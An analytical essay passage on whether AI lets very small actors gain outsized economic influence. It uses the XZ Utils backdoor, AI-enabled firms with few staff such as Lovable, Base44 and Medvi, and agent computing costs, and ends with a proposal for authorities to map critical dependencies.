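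Many audited companies distributed XZ Utils or ran it on their servers. They could have seen how few people maintained it, since the mailing list and the record of contributions were public. The back door was harder to find. Jia Tan had disguised the malicious code as test data and put the script that activated it in the release packages but not in the public source repository. Comparing the two would have revealed a difference, but nobody seems to have compared them in the five weeks before Freund's discovery. Freund worked for a large company, but he wasn't auditing XZ Utils when he noticed the delay.

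XZ Utils earns nothing from its users, so it has a Domar weight of zero, and Hulten's theorem would imply that losing it would have no effect on economic output. The theorem assumes that prices reflect what things are worth, which is false for a free program that so many others rely on. The software company in the building-supplies example involved the same kind of dependence. Baqaee and Farhi's qualification still partly applies, because Linux developers could quickly replace XZ Utils with an older version once Freund had raised the alarm. The danger came from nobody knowing before then that they needed to replace it.

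The actual damage seems to have been small, and no one knows how much a successful attack would have cost. AI had no known part in the attack or in Archegos's collapse. But a volunteer with too little time has good reason to let an agent review contributions and publish new versions. If the maintainer of such a project did that, that delegation could affect more computers than the combined delegations of thousands of ordinary small firms, and no threshold based on sales or staff would apply to it.

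### Companies with very few employees

Even without AI, a firm with few employees can have a large economic weight, as Archegos did. Press reports since 2025 suggest that AI is now making this possible in ordinary business too. Most of the companies in these reports are private and publish little, so their figures may be unreliable.

Lovable, a Swedish company whose AI builds software from written instructions, announced in July 2025 that it had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue with 45 full-time employees. Annual recurring revenue is the latest month's subscription revenue multiplied by 12, not money already earned. Lovable had launched its product eight months earlier. If subscriptions grew steadily from zero over that time, customers had paid about $33 million, or less if growth was faster towards the end, which is still a lot for 45 people.

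Base44, an Israeli company with a similar product, sold for $80 million after six months. The price is reliable because the buyer, Wix, is a listed company and announced it to investors. Base44 became known as a one-person start-up. Its founder, Maor Shlomo, was the only owner, but he had eight employees by the time of the sale.

The boldest claim concerns Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online. The New York Times reported in April 2026 that Medvi had sales of $401 million in 2025, expected $1.8 billion in 2026, and had only two staff, the founder and his brother. The founder had used AI for much of the programming, advertising and customer service. But other companies supplied the doctors, pharmacies and shipping, so Medvi's revenue per employee reflects outsourcing at least as much as AI.

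The Food and Drug Administration had sent Medvi a warning letter in February 2026 over misleading claims about its drugs. The letter shows that a regulator can notice a two-person firm that advertises to the public. Medvi's website showed what the firm told customers, but not the decisions it left to AI. The letter doesn't confirm or contradict the sales figure, which outsiders can't check in public accounts because private American companies don't have to publish any.

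The three companies had 45, eight and two employees, so a rule that starts at 50 would not have covered any of them. None of them made up much of the economy. Medvi's reported sales for 2025 are 0.0013% of a $30 trillion GDP, and even $1.8 billion would be 0.006%, slightly less than the imaginary firm's share in the first example. Customers can also buy the same kinds of product from many competitors. AI does seem to let a handful of people run a business that would once have needed dozens or hundreds, but these cases fall far short of showing that such a business can rival one of the 100 largest.

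### Capability and computing power

Small actors can use AI that is nearly as good as the best available. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. That lag hardly matters in running a business, since most organizations take much longer than four months to change how they work, but it matters more when actors are working against each other. If a new closed model can find weaknesses in software that older ones miss, the companies that have it first get about four months to repair them before open-weight models can find them too.

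A small actor can avoid even this lag by paying for a closed model, unless it wants to hide its requests from the provider.

The number of agents they can run is a much greater obstacle for small actors. Anthropic has reported running about 30,000 agents at once on one internal platform. If each agent needs $2 of computing power an hour, running 20 agents around the clock would cost about $350,000 a year, which a successful small firm could afford, while running 30,000 would cost about $526 million.

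How much this cost holds a small actor back depends on the task. An insurer that receives a million claims a month needs enough computing power to process them all, and clever engineering won't reduce that by much. The same is true of lending, customer support and most other routine work. An actor can't become decisive by share in these fields without a lot of computing power, and usually a lot of customers and money too.

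Large organizations also have an advantage in searching for rare opportunities, but a small actor may still succeed. If a program has one serious flaw, and each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it on any given day, twenty agents would need 500 days on average. A laboratory's 30,000 agents would have a 95% chance of finding it on the first day. Large organizations will therefore find most flaws before a small attacker does if they look for them in the software that others depend on, but the XZ Utils case suggests that they may not be looking. Defenders also have to get every serious flaw repaired on every machine, because an attacker needs only one that somebody has overlooked.

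Some kinds of influence need hardly any computing power. Jia Tan needed patience and a position of trust in the right project. A small firm can also influence an industry by showing that a risky form of delegation works. If a 12-person lender stops requiring human approval and makes money, large banks can copy the method within months, even if the lender never takes one per cent of their customers. The lender's Domar weight would stay negligible, but Hulten's theorem concerns effects on output, and people could lose a good deal of influence over lending while output stayed the same or rose.

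A firm with few employees could also run many agents. With ten employees and Archegos's $36 billion, a firm could rent as much computing power as a laboratory if a cloud company had it to spare. The cloud company would certainly notice such a customer. The firm would be relying on a larger organization, just as the small actors above depended on larger organizations for most of their reach. Archegos used banks' money, Medvi used other companies' doctors and pharmacies, and Jia Tan relied on Linux distributors to deliver the back door.

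This gives the concentration claim a partial answer to the capable-few view, because an authority can require the larger organization to check whom it is helping. Such checks can fail badly when the client is profitable, as they did at Credit Suisse. They also can't work for an actor that has what it needs on its own machines, though such an actor is limited to the computing power it owns. To find the small actors that others depend on, an authority would do better to start with the users. It could require banks, utilities and government departments to list the suppliers and free programs they couldn't replace within a week, and then find out who maintains them and whether a person still reviews the updates.
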